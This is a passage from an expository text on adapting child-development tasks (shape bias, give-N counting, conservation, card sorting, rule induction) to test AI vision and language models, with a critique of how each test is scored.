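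To check whether Gable just liked small toys, the researchers taught him a new word for a medium-sized object. He still tended to choose objects of the same size. After living with the original dax for 39 days, he tended to choose by texture instead. Nobody had told him what "dax" meant, so none of these choices was a mistake, but they show that the task can detect preferences other than the one children have.

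### From toys to image classifiers

In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) adapted the task for Inception, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. Inception doesn't understand speech, so they couldn't tell it that something was a dax. Instead, they used the numbers that represent a picture in the network just before it chooses a category.

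Each trial used three pictures, showing a main object, an object of the same shape but a different colour, and an object of the same colour but a different shape. The main object might be a silver tuning fork, and the alternatives a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. A program compared the numbers for the three pictures and gave the main object the name of the alternative whose numbers were closer to its own. The shape bias was the proportion of trials in which the same-shaped object was the closer match, so 0.5 meant no preference.

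Inception scored 0.68 on photographs of objects from Linda Smith's laboratory and 0.97 on pictures the researchers found online. The first score comes from 50 trials, but these used only ten sets of objects, each on five backgrounds, so it is weaker evidence than 50 independent trials would provide.

The researchers then trained 15 copies of the network that differed only in their random starting values. On the laboratory pictures, the copies' shape bias averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.05, although they all sorted photographs about equally accurately. As with children, one copy's shape bias is therefore not a reliable guide to the others'.

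In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and had networks classify them. The network ResNet-50 mostly chose by texture, with a shape bias of about 20%, while people strongly favoured shape.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, noticed several differences between the test that used a cat with elephant skin and the children's task. The elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, the objects were familiar, and the network saw one picture at a time rather than comparing several. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore used sets of three pictures, much as Ritter and colleagues had, but compared shape with texture.

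ResNet-50 had a shape bias of only 2% on the original pictures, which made it look even less like a child. When the researchers gradually removed the texture from the background, every network moved towards shape. On a plain white background, ResNet-50 slightly preferred shape, and several other networks chose it 70% to 80% of the time, including one trained on video from a camera worn on a young child's head.

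An untrained version of ResNet-50 also seemed to prefer shape, possibly because two objects of the same shape in the middle of a picture cover many of the same pixels. Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects around, and later replaced them with 16 simple new shapes covered in 16 new textures. With the new shapes in different positions, the untrained network showed almost no preference, and several trained networks chose shape more often than their untrained versions did. This test is the closest of the three to the dax experiment, and the networks generally had a weaker shape bias on it than on the familiar silhouettes.

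### Why two measures of shape bias disagree

Ritter's group found a shape bias in a test that set shape against colour, and Geirhos's group found a texture bias in a test that set shape against texture. The two results are compatible, because a network that gives most weight to texture, less to shape and least to colour would produce both.

The scores also leave out different things. Geirhos's method counts an answer only if it matches the shape or the texture. Suppose a network sees 100 pictures of cats with elephant skin and answers "cat" for 10, "elephant" for 40 and something else for 50. Its shape bias is 10 out of 50, or 20%, because the other 50 answers aren't counted. The method with three pictures uses every trial, but records a choice even when the two alternatives are almost equally close.

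A shape-bias score also depends on how much the alternatives differ in shape and in colour. If the shapes are nearly identical and the colours are bright red and dark blue, a network or a child may well choose by colour. Differences in shape and colour have no common unit of measurement, so a shape bias of 70% is always specific to the pictures used.

With vision-language models, testers can ask the question in words again. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, tested Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Claude with new photographs of toy blocks in ten shapes and four colours. They also gave the models descriptions of the same blocks. There were three tasks:

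- **One category:** The model learns a made-up name for three objects of the same shape and colour, then says whether the name also applies to a new object that matches only in shape or only in colour.
- **Two categories:** The model learns, for instance, that a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", then names a yellow cube.
- **Odd one out:** The model sees a set such as several green cubes, a green cylinder and a yellow cube. If it picks the cylinder, it has grouped the rest by shape.

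The models generally preferred shape to colour. The preference was usually stronger with photographs than with descriptions, although Claude and GPT-4o showed signs of the reverse in the odd-one-out task. With descriptions, the models relied more on shape when it was mentioned first, as in "an object that has shape cube and color red", than when colour was. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat whatever comes first as more important, because people often mention the most useful information first.

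The score was the proportion of choices by shape minus the proportion by colour. When Claude and GPT-4o did the one-category task with descriptions that varied the word order, they did not extend the name to anything and so scored zero, as would a model that extended it to everything. Researchers should therefore report the separate rates for shape and colour as well as the score, to distinguish a model that has learned a very narrow meaning for the word from one that has learned a very broad meaning.

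### Stretching a new word too far

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined how broadly models apply a new word. They used image generators to create 90 things: 30 familiar ones, 30 combinations such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and 30 entirely new ones. They then changed each picture in 11 ways, such as removing parts, bending the shape or shifting the colour, with up to 20 steps for each kind of change. This gave 19,176 images in all.

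The researchers tested Qwen2-VL, Idefics-3, Molmo-2, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the new names in three ways. In the first test, the models saw several captioned pictures, including one with the new name, and supplied a name for a changed version of that picture. In the second, the researchers measured the probability that the three open models assigned to the new name. In the third, the models saw the original and changed pictures and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the name. Thirty adults made 2,400 ratings of the same kind.

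The models used new names least often for familiar things. If the researchers called a chair a "blomwich", GPT-4o Mini in particular tended to keep calling it a chair. Children also resist a second name for something they can already name, so this doesn't show that the model failed to learn the new word.

People and models both lowered their ratings most when an object gained or lost parts or changed shape. Most models' ratings stayed close to 7 when only the colour or size changed. This alone doesn't prove a shape bias, because the steps for different kinds of change may not be equally large. But people rated many of the same pictures, and the reported correlations between their ratings and the models' ratings range from about 0.69 to 0.93.

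The models gave much higher ratings than people did for keeping the name. After ten rounds of removing parts or bending the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models' ratings were between 4 and 6. A forced-choice test would have hidden this difference, because a model that has to choose one of two objects can't accept or reject both.

Ratings have a different weakness, because a model may agree with almost anything. Tür and colleagues checked this by showing Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of completely different objects. Its most common rating was 3, but it gave 30% of the pairs a 6. So at least some of its apparent overuse of new words came from a general tendency to agree. The researchers didn't report this check for the other four models.

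The pictures are another source of error. The researchers checked 100 examples of the more complicated changes and judged 18% to be noisy or otherwise undesirable. The people in the study were all adults, so the results can't show whether the models stretch words more than a two-year-old would.

### A childlike preference is not a right answer

The most useful feature for naming an object depends on what the name is for, so a higher shape bias isn't always a better score. Ritter and colleagues give the example of a system that sorts fruit, where colour often matters more than shape and a strong shape bias could make the system worse.

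Children's preferences also depend on the kind of thing being named and the language they are learning. Kucker and colleagues report that English-speaking children tend to match by material when a nonsolid substance is called "some dax". By age three, they match by both shape and texture when an object has eyes or shoes that make it look alive. Japanese-speaking children already do this at two. A model that always chose by shape would therefore be less childlike than one that sometimes used other properties.

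Psychologists care about the shape bias because it is linked to word learning. It becomes robust around the time children start learning nouns faster, and teaching it early has helped children learn nouns faster outside the laboratory. The same may not be true of models. Across Ritter's 15 networks, shape bias had no clear relationship with accuracy, but the networks were so similar in accuracy that the study had little chance of detecting one.

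Matching people's preferences is still useful when a person and a model have to share a new word. If someone shows a household robot an unfamiliar tool, calls it a "dax" and later asks for another dax, the robot needs to guess which differences that person would ignore. To test this, researchers should compare the robot's choices with those of people who would use the word with it, on the kinds of object they would talk about.

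## Testing counting and number

Children can often recite number words long before they know what the words mean. Most learn to say a list such as "one, two, three, four, five" between the ages of two and three, but many who can do this cannot hand over five toys. Language models pose the same problem for testers, because a model can learn to put number words in order just from its training text.

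### What a child has to learn

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, list five principles of counting that the psychologists Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel described in 1978:

- One-to-one: each object gets exactly one number word.
- Stable order: the number words always come in the same order.
- Cardinality: the last number word gives the total.
- Abstraction: the same procedure works for any kind of thing.
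- Order irrelevance: the total is the same whichever object comes first.

A child can follow some of these principles and break others. A child who points twice at the same toy breaks the one-to-one principle but may still know that the last number word gives the total. Another may count five toys correctly without realising that "five" answers the question "how many?"

*Can Generative Multimodal Models Count to Ten?* (Rane, Ku and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study of three-year-olds who could recite up to "ten" but could not correctly produce sets of more than two objects. These children did not know that "eight" was a better label than "four" for a set of eight objects. But once an adult told them there were eight, they knew "four" was wrong.

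### Scoring the give-N task

In the give-N task, an experimenter asks the child to give a puppet some number of toys, such as five lemons, from a larger pile. This is harder than saying how many toys are on the table, because the child has to remember the number and stop when they reach it.

Children typically pass the task one number at a time. Most become "one-knowers" by two and a half to three years old, giving one toy when asked for one and an unreliable number when asked for more. A few months later they become two-knowers, then three-knowers and sometimes four-knowers. After that they seem to grasp the principle behind counting, and can give any number they can count to. The usual explanation is that they have worked out that each number word means one more than the word before it.

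By the usual standard, a child knows a number if they give at least twice as many right answers as wrong ones (Dulberg, Webb and Cohen, 2021, *Modelling the development of counting with memory-augmented neural networks*). For example, a child who is asked three times for each number from one to five must get a number right at least twice to be counted as knowing it.

| Number requested | Toys given on the three trials | Right |
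|---|---|---|
| One | 1, 1, 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Two | 2, 2, 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Three | 3, 5, 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Four | 3, 3, 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Five | 3, 6, 4 | 0 of 3 |

The scorer has to look at what the child gave for other numbers as well as at the right answers. One child passed when asked for one, two and three toys, and so would count as a three-knower on right answers alone. But the child gave three toys six times, and the experimenter had asked for three on only two of those occasions. Perhaps the child thinks that "three" and "four" both mean "a few". The child gave exactly two toys only when asked for two, so "two-knower" is a safer description.

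With only three trials, a child can also pass by luck. A child who doesn't know "three" and takes three, four, five or six toys at random will pass the test for that number about 16% of the time. With six trials and the same pass mark, the chance drops to about 4%.

Dulberg and colleagues note that psychologists disagree about the stages. Some evidence suggests that children's early number meanings are more approximate than the stage labels imply, and other researchers doubt that children suddenly grasp a general principle at the end. Children's performance also depends on context. Rane and colleagues mention a boy of 26 months who gave one treat to each of his dogs but could not, or would not, give one dried pea to each of his toy trains.

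### When a model skips a number

The stages assume that a child who knows "five" also knows "three". A model that passes at five and fails at three doesn't fit any stage. A scorer who stops at the first failure would call it a two-knower, and one who looks for the highest pass would call it a five-knower. Neither label would help us predict how it does at four or six.

xAI's Grok 4.20 has a profile of this kind in Jia and colleagues' results, although in their test models had to say how many objects were in a photograph rather than produce a requested number of objects. It was right on 90% of photographs with five objects and 60% of those with four. Under the two-thirds pass mark, it passes for two, three, five, six and nine, but not for four, seven, eight or ten.

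There were only ten photographs of each number, so the difference between nine right answers and six could easily be chance. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is a clearer case, because it was right on all 30 photographs with eight, nine or ten objects but on only six of the ten with seven. However, several other models also had trouble with seven, so those photographs may have been unusually hard. The give-N task avoids this problem because the child takes toys from the same pile whatever the number.

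### Asking an image generator for seven apples

Rane and colleagues wanted a test closer to give-N, so they used a model that produces pictures of objects. Parti, Google's image generator, builds a picture piece by piece from a written prompt. The researchers tested versions with 350 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. They chose 40 foods and animals whose names most children know before age three, and asked for between 1 and 15 of each, with prompts such as "seven apples". People then counted the objects in the pictures.

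The largest version was fairly reliable up to four and better than the others at five and six, but it struggled from seven onwards. Rane and colleagues compare this performance with that of children aged about three or four. Children soon begin to learn the larger numbers quickly, but none of the three versions seemed to have made that step.

All three versions improved at nine. The two larger ones often drew nine objects as a three-by-three grid, and Rane and colleagues suggest that such pictures may be common in the training data. If so, the models had learned what nine objects often look like without learning that nine is one more than eight.

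Unusual descriptions made the models less accurate. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the correlation between the number requested and the number drawn was 0.78 for prompts such as "three fluffy dogs" and 0.49 for prompts such as "three spiky dogs". Rane and colleagues compare this to how children's number skills depend on context. But a spiky dog may be hard to draw, which adds a demand unrelated to number that children don't face in the give-N task, because they don't have to make the toys.

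Dulberg and colleagues had earlier tested for the missing step directly. They trained small neural networks on a simplified give-N task with numbers up to ten, then tested them on 11 to 15. The networks already had the number sequence up to 15, much as a child may recite higher numbers than they can give. A network with a separate memory for the number sequence learned all ten numbers in all 30 attempts and did well on numbers above ten. A small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, reached the pass mark for all ten in only 3 of 30 attempts and failed on numbers above ten. It had a single layer, so its failure is weak evidence about today's models, but training on some numbers and testing on higher ones is a good way to look for a general rule.

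Newer image generators still have trouble with large numbers. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) asked for pictures of up to 100 objects and scored each from 0 to 1 by how close its estimated count was to the number requested. When the request was for a single kind of object, none of the five commercial systems reached 0.75 for 1 to 25 objects or scored above 0.16 for 76 to 100. Some of the pictures are old, such as OpenAI's, which came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025.

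Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that some objects disappear because they merge. Suppose a picture has room for 100 separate objects and each one lands in a random place. On average, about 9.6 of 10 objects would be visible, but only about 40 of 50. A system could therefore get the number wrong without misunderstanding the number word. Asking for a grid gave better results than asking for a natural scene or a random arrangement, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

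In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked whether large number words have any effect. The generators they tested turn random noise into a picture. If the noise stays the same and only the number in the prompt changes, a generator that follows the number should draw more objects when the number is larger.

For requests from two to eight, all five open models were fairly good at drawing more objects when asked for more. For requests between 12 and 25, Qwen-Image drew more objects for the larger request in 78% of the pairs whose counts differed, FLUX.2 [klein] in 73%, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in 57% and FLUX.1-dev in 47%. A result of 50% would mean that the requested number had no consistent effect.

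Counting only exact matches would have hidden much of this difference. When asked for 12 to 30 objects, Stable Diffusion drew exactly the right number in 4% of pictures. In Yue and Vance's simulations, a system that loosely followed the requested number was exactly right only 5% to 7% of the time.

Yue and Vance also started Stable Diffusion from a faint grid with the right number of objects. It then drew the right number in 59% of pictures, compared with 4% from the prompt alone. It could evidently draw that many separate objects, so it failed from the prompt alone mainly because the number word wasn't guiding the picture, rather than because objects merged.

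### Giving the model a finger

Children need a procedure to count more than about four objects, such as touching each toy as they say a number word or pushing the counted ones aside. Jia and colleagues gave vision-language models a version of these actions to see whether it would help and where the counting went wrong.

When a model gives the coordinates of an object, a program draws a numbered tag there and returns the marked picture. The program then prompts the model to check whether each tag is on a different object and whether any object is untagged. Other tools enlarge part of the picture, grey out counted objects or add a grid. None of these tools can recognise anything, so the model has to find every object itself. Because the program numbers the tags, the test doesn't measure stable order.

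There were seven main conditions:

| Condition | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Direct | Gives only a number |
| Step by step | Reasons in words, then gives a number |
| List | Writes the coordinates of each object without seeing them marked |
| Tag | Places numbered tags, looks at the result and can add more |
| Tag and zoom | Can also enlarge parts of the picture |
| Full toolbox | Can also grey out objects and add a grid |
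| Tiles | Lists the objects in four overlapping parts, which a program combines |

The 682 pictures were dot arrays, photographs of 8 to 80 objects and photographs of 2 to 10 objects. The test covered nine models, but only the three cheapest ran all seven conditions. The table shows results for the pictures that were given to every model. "Counting range" is the largest number of dots up to which a model's estimated accuracy stays at 80% or more when it answers directly. "Pointing error" is the typical distance between a tag and its object, as a percentage of the picture's shorter side.

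| Model | Counting range | Dots: direct / tag (% right) | 2–10 objects: direct / tag (% right) | Pointing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100 / 94 | 89 / 87 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 96 / 96 | 92 / 90 | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 72 / 62 | 74 / 82 | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 36 / 50 | 71 / 71 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 48 / 36 | 66 / 79 | 0.9% |
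| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 48 / 18 | 67 / 66 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 52 / 38 | 62 / 58 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 54 / 28 | 59 / 68 | 2.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 66 / 50 | 74 / 76 | 3.4% |

The counting range has the same weakness as the children's stages, because it assumes that accuracy never rises as the number of dots increases. Grok 4.20 has the shortest range, but it counted more of the dot arrays correctly than five models with longer ranges. A few mistakes on small arrays can greatly shorten the range, and the 95% confidence interval for Grok 4.20's range is 3 to 20.

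The tags mostly didn't help. On photographs with 2 to 10 objects, four models did better with tags, but only Qwen3-VL-32B's gain was statistically reliable. On photographs with 8 to 80 objects, tagging made no reliable difference for any model, whereas simply reasoning in words raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 23% to 41%.

For some models, the tags added a task demand. On regular dot arrays, even the tags that counted as hits for GPT-5 mini were typically 40 pixels from the centre of a dot with a radius of 14 pixels. Jia and colleagues conclude that tags help only models that can point precisely, and that the models that lose accuracy are imprecise pointers. This is partly right, but Qwen3-VL-8B pointed about as precisely as Gemini 3.1 Pro and still did reliably worse on dots with tags.

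### What the tags revealed

The tags are more useful for finding out why an answer is wrong. In one photograph of 25 apples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tagged 24 different apples and answered 24. It had missed one apple, but it had not counted any twice, and its answer matched its last tag.

In the crowded photographs, models that could point precisely erred mostly by skipping objects. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed 38 of every 100 objects and double-counted about four. Children also skip objects more often than they count them twice.

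Tests of cardinality, the principle that the last number in a count gives the total, were harder to interpret. Grok 4.5's answer matched its number of tags in only 37% of cases. This could reflect a failure to apply the principle, but a different answer is also reasonable if the model detects that some of its tags are wrong. When models' answers differed from their tag counts, the answers were closer to the true number 83% of the time.

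To test order irrelevance, the researchers told four models to tag the dots in 68 arrays from top to bottom and then from bottom to top. They also repeated each order to check whether the totals varied even when the order stayed the same. Qwen3-VL-8B reached the same total on 65% of arrays when the order was repeated, but on only 13% when it was reversed. Gemini 3.7 Flash's totals matched about 86% of the time in both cases.

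Children count neat rows more accurately than scattered objects, and arrangement had a more childlike effect on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite when it was tested with tags. It was right on 90% of regular arrays, 79% of random ones and 71% of clustered ones. With direct answers, the order was reversed, and it was right on 51% of regular arrays, 58% of random ones and 67% of clustered ones.

Jia and colleagues also tested whether the models used the tags to count, since a model could instead estimate the total first and then place that many tags. They secretly removed one correct tag before showing the picture to the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the object again in 84% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 57%. Both usually answered with the number of tags visible at the end. Jia and colleagues conclude that models that can point do their counting through the tags.

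Another of their experiments suggests that this claim is too strong. When Gemini 3.7 Flash could place only one tag at a time, it left 68% of the dots untagged but still gave the right total for 85% of the arrays, so it can't have read those totals off its tags. The results from removing tags show that tags can affect its answer, but it must also have another way to count.

In the direct condition, the models wrote only a number, but several first did reasoning that the researchers couldn't see. Grok 4.20 typically used about 1,900 hidden reasoning tokens per answer. A direct answer may therefore not be a quick estimate, so comparing direct answers with tagging doesn't cleanly separate estimating from counting.

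Reasoning in words also has limits. With 80 or more dots, Gemini 3.7 Flash counted row by row in six cases and got all six exactly right. In the other 24 cases, it estimated the number in each region and added up the estimates, and only eight of those totals were right.

Jia and colleagues see their method as a way to diagnose counting, not to improve it. They think the models, like young children, estimate well but lack a reliable counting procedure. Unlike children, who internalize the procedure through practice, these models don't carry anything they learn from the tags over to the next picture. The comparison with children is loose because no children took this test, whereas children take the mathematics task in LEVANTE-bench. All nine models also ran at low reasoning effort, although more effort barely improved object counting in Humanity's First Exam.

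### Spreading out the coins

A child may count two rows of coins correctly and still think that moving the coins changes how many there are. Piaget tested this by lining up two equal rows, spreading one out and asking whether they still had the same number. Younger children tend to say that the longer row has more. *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation Without Understanding More-or-Less* (Luo, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) reports that children under about five to seven generally fail such conservation tasks, and that most become good at them after seven or eight. They usually master number and length before liquid volume.

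In 1974, the psychologists James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson objected that the questioning misleads children, who may take the deliberate rearrangement and the repeated question as hints that the number has changed. In their version of the test, a "naughty" teddy bear disturbed the row, apparently by accident, and many more of the four- to six-year-olds said the number was still the same.

The wording may mislead models in the opposite direction. Conservation is a textbook example, and the textbook answer is "the same".

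The 2024 study tested GPT-4o and four other models. The researchers showed each transformation in three pictures: the objects before, a hand moving them, and the objects afterwards. GPT-4o was right on 97.4% of these tasks, but it answered only 22.1% of the number questions correctly when shown a single picture of two rows. When it was wrong, it always chose the denser row as having more, whereas children who make mistakes choose the longer one. The researchers concluded that models know the law of conservation but don't understand "more" and "less".

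Nothing was ever added or taken away in this study's transformation tasks, so a model could get every question right by always answering "the same".

Some of the same researchers fixed this two years later in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026). They made 192 videos in which a number, length, size or volume stayed the same, matched each with a video in which it changed, and showed frames from the videos to 112 models. Models that did better when the quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed, as we would expect if many of them favoured the answer "the same".

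In a follow-up check, 62 models were given a blank white picture in place of every frame, and they still answered "the same" more than 70% of the time. GPT-4o's high score in 2024 is therefore poor evidence that it understood conservation.

Requiring a model to get both videos in a pair right removes the benefit of always giving the same answer. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision got both right in more than a third of the pairs. The paper treats a third as the chance level, but a model guessing evenly among three answers would get both right only a ninth of the time. So some of the other models may have done better than guessing, though none came close to the six adults, who averaged 98%.

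Even the paired test does not isolate number conservation, because both rows of coins are visible in the last picture and a model can count them and ignore what happened before. If the rows were hidden after the movement, the model would have to work out from the movement itself whether the number had changed.

### Counting letters and words

Counting the r's in "strawberry" tests something different from counting dots. Before a model receives any text, a program splits it into tokens. The usual method for choosing the tokens starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most common adjacent pair, so common strings of letters become single tokens. "Strawberry" might reach the model as "str", "aw" and "berry", each represented by a number. To count the r's, the model has to know how each token is spelled. This is a little like asking someone to count the r's in a word they have heard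 but not seen.

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) uses tokenization to explain why, until recently, language models confidently miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Tokenization also complicates the control of replacing real words with random letters. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a token covered an average of 3.2 characters of English but only 1.9 characters of random text. Replacing words with random letters therefore splits the text into smaller pieces, as well as making it less familiar to the model.

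Splitting text into tokens only partly explains why models miscount letters. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy at counting letters depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the word was split. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, gave five models a spelling test and found that the models could generally spell their tokens.

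McCoy and colleagues also had the models count the words in a list. Accuracy often peaked at multiples of ten, which are especially common in written text. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 words but miscounted 29. Its accuracy was more closely related to how common a number was (a correlation of 0.84) than to how large it was (0.70).

A child who counts to 30 has to count to 29 first, so these peaks suggest that the models were partly guessing a likely number. Testing them only on lists of 10, 20 and 30 words would have overestimated their ability to count. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3, answered without step-by-step reasoning, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

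Small models still do badly at counting letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" most of the time.

Leading models now count the r's in "strawberry" correctly, but that question has become a poor test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents signs that developers have trained recent models on it. In November 2025, small changes, such as adding an extra r to the word, could still make ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini answer wrongly. The paper shows failures selected after a few attempts, so we don't know how common they were. A year later, in Humanity's First Exam, the smallest models made nearly all the mistakes in carrying out simple procedures on text.

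A model can avoid much of the difficulty by writing the word out one letter at a time. Each letter then usually becomes its own token, and the model can number the r's as it goes. A model that can run code may instead count them with a one-line program. A letter-counting score therefore means little unless the tester reports whether the model could reason in writing or use tools.

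## Testing rule-following and rule-switching

Counting means applying one rule repeatedly. Other developmental tasks draw on at least four abilities: following a stated rule, working out a rule from examples, switching from one rule to another, and holding back a habitual response. Psychologists designed some of the best-known of these tasks for adults rather than children.

| Ability | Task | Designed for | What the test-taker does |
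|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying a stated rule | Dimensional Change Card Sort, first half | Young children | Sorts cards by colour when told to |
| Working out a rule | Syllable patterns | Infants | Hears "ga ti ga" and similar strings, then new syllables in the same or another pattern |
| Working out a rule | Picture analogies | Young children | Sees how one toy changes and picks the same change for another |
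| Changing rules | Dimensional Change Card Sort, second half | Young children | Sorts the same kind of cards by shape when told to |
| Changing rules | Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Adults | Finds the sorting rule from feedback, and finds a new one when it changes without warning |
| Holding back a habit | A-not-B search | Infants | Looks for a toy in a new hiding place after finding it several times in an old one |
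| Holding back a habit | Stroop task | Adults | Names the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue |
| Holding back a habit | Flanker task | Adults | Responds to the middle letter in a row and ignores the others |

Several tasks need more than one of these abilities. For example, a low score on the Wisconsin test may mean that the test-taker never found the first rule and so had no rule to switch from.

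Psychologists often adapt the adult tasks for children. *Mapping Executive Function Tasks for Children* (Felizardo, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 studies of children aged five to nine and found 28 different tasks, including a flanker task with fish. Even the same task varied between studies. In a go/no-go task, a child must respond to some pictures but not others, and the proportion differed from study to study. A child who has to press a button for nine pictures out of ten builds up a stronger habit of pressing than one who presses it for half of them, so their scores aren't comparable.

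### Sorting by colour, then by shape

Douglas Frye, Philip Zelazo and Tibor Palfai introduced the Dimensional Change Card Sort in the 1990s. A typical session goes like this:

1. The experimenter puts out two trays, one marked with a blue rabbit and the other with a red boat.
2. The child gets cards that show red rabbits and blue boats, so every card matches one tray in colour and the other in shape.
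3. The experimenter explains the "colour game", in which red things go in one tray and blue things in the other. The child sorts about six cards.
4. The experimenter announces the "shape game", in which rabbits go in one tray and boats in the other. The child sorts about six more.

Many three-year-olds keep sorting by colour even though the experimenter repeats the new rule before each card. When asked where the rabbits go in the shape game, they often point to the correct tray and then put the next rabbit in the wrong one. They also have trouble switching when the shape game comes first, so they aren't simply fonder of colour. Most children can switch by age five.

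Psychologists disagree about why young children perseverate in this way. Zelazo thinks that they can't yet use a higher rule to choose between the two games' rules, such as "if we are playing the shape game, look at the shape". Others think that the children have trouble shifting their attention away from whichever feature mattered first.

A text version of this task may test very little. The prompt would say that rabbits go in the left tray and boats in the right, describe a red rabbit, and ask where it goes. A model could answer correctly from those sentences alone, without taking the earlier colour game into account. Three-year-olds also hear the new rule just before each card, but the six cards they have already sorted by colour strongly influence their choices. Six earlier answers may have almost no influence on a model trained to follow the latest instruction.

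The test lacks a control in which the model plays the shape game without playing the colour game first. If a model sorts every card correctly in both versions, the colour game created no conflict, and the result shows only that the model can follow a stated rule. If the model does worse after the colour game, the old rule is interfering with the new one. Testers could also increase the number of colour cards from six to sixty to see whether more practice with the old rule makes switching harder.

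Gemini 4 Carbon's results on the rule-based items in Humanity's First Exam suggest that leading models now rarely fail to follow simple stated rules when they have room to reason.

Rules that contradict what a model learned in training are harder to follow, at least for small models. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) tested four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on prompts that gave a familiar word a new meaning. The usual meaning interfered in 71% to 95% of observations, depending on the model. Interference was strongest when the new meaning was arbitrary, and stronger when the prompt presented it as a game rule than when the prompt resembled a technical document. A card sort based on redefined words might therefore test a model's control better than one with rabbits and boats, because the model would have to override a habit learned from billions of sentences instead of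 six cards.

### Patterns of syllables

Infants seem to pick up some rules without instruction. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable strings. Some infants heard an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". The researchers then played both patterns with new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Nearly all the infants attended longer to the pattern they had not heard before.

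Because the syllables were new, infants couldn't succeed by remembering particular sounds. They might still have noticed only that ABB strings contain an immediate repetition and ABA strings don't. The researchers therefore also compared ABB with AAB, which both contain an immediate repetition, and infants told these apart too. Marcus argued that the simple neural networks of the time could not extend such a rule to new syllables, and other researchers replied with networks that they said could.

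A tester could give a language model a dozen ABA strings followed by "wo fe", then compare the probabilities of "wo" and "fe" as the next syllable. The same test after a dozen ABB strings would serve as a control. A model that only tends to return to the earlier syllable would favour "wo" both times, while one that has picked up the pattern should switch to "fe" after the ABB strings. The syllables should be new, because the original ones appear in many textbooks.

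Even a clear success would mean less for a model than for an infant, because an infant hears each string only briefly and has to remember the pattern, while a model still has all the examples in its input.

### From noticing a change to applying it

The puzzles in ConceptARC also require working out a rule, but they use abstract grids. Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024), in *KIVA*, wanted rules that a three-year-old could work out, so they used pictures of toys and household objects that change in colour, size, number or orientation. Each trial has up to three steps:

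1. The test-taker sees an object before and after a change, and says what kind of change it was. There are four main choices, so the chance level is 25%.
2. If the first answer is right, the test-taker says exactly how the object changed, for example that one more was added. The chance level is 33%.
3. The test-taker sees a new object and picks the picture in which it has changed in the same way. The chance level is again 33%.

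The researchers tested 250 adults, 42 children aged three to five, and four models. Two of the models were OpenAI's GPT-4V and o1 (in a version from December 2024), and the other two were the open models LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS. Adults were nearly perfect at every step, and children scored well above chance. The models were often good at the first step, where three of them beat the children at recognising changes in colour and rotation. The models did worse at the second step and worse still at the third. The best model, o1, did better with colour and size than with the other changes, and it did worse than the children on number and reflection.

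Part of the decline between the last two steps comes from the test's design. The second step includes only trials where the test-taker got the first step right, while the third includes all trials. Suppose a model gets the first step right on 70% of trials and then describes 80% of those changes correctly. It scores 80% on the second step but gets both steps right on only 56% of all trials. A third-step score of 60% would look like a drop, even if the model had applied every rule it found and guessed correctly on a few of the other trials.

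A further experiment supports the conclusion that applying a rule is a separate problem from inferring it. The researchers told the models exactly how the first object had changed, but the models still often failed to pick the right picture for number, rotation and reflection. Lack of the rule can't explain these failures. The models may have had trouble telling the pictures apart, since a model told that a toy should turn 90 degrees still has to identify the picture that shows that turn.

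The step-by-step questions also helped the children. In a follow-up without the first two questions, children chose the right picture less often, while adults were just as accurate but slower. The questions made no difference to o1 on number problems, helped it on rotation problems and hurt it on reflection problems. So the children's lead over a model depends partly on whether an adult first asks them what changed.

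The comparisons for each type of change are rough. Each child did ten trials, two for each type, which gives 84 answers per type. If children's true success rate were 80%, a sample of that size would typically give a rate within about nine points of it. The researchers also excluded children who failed a practice trial three times, even with feedback. None of the ten children who tried a harder version for adults, with more kinds of change, did better than guessing. On that version, o1 came close to adults only on colour.

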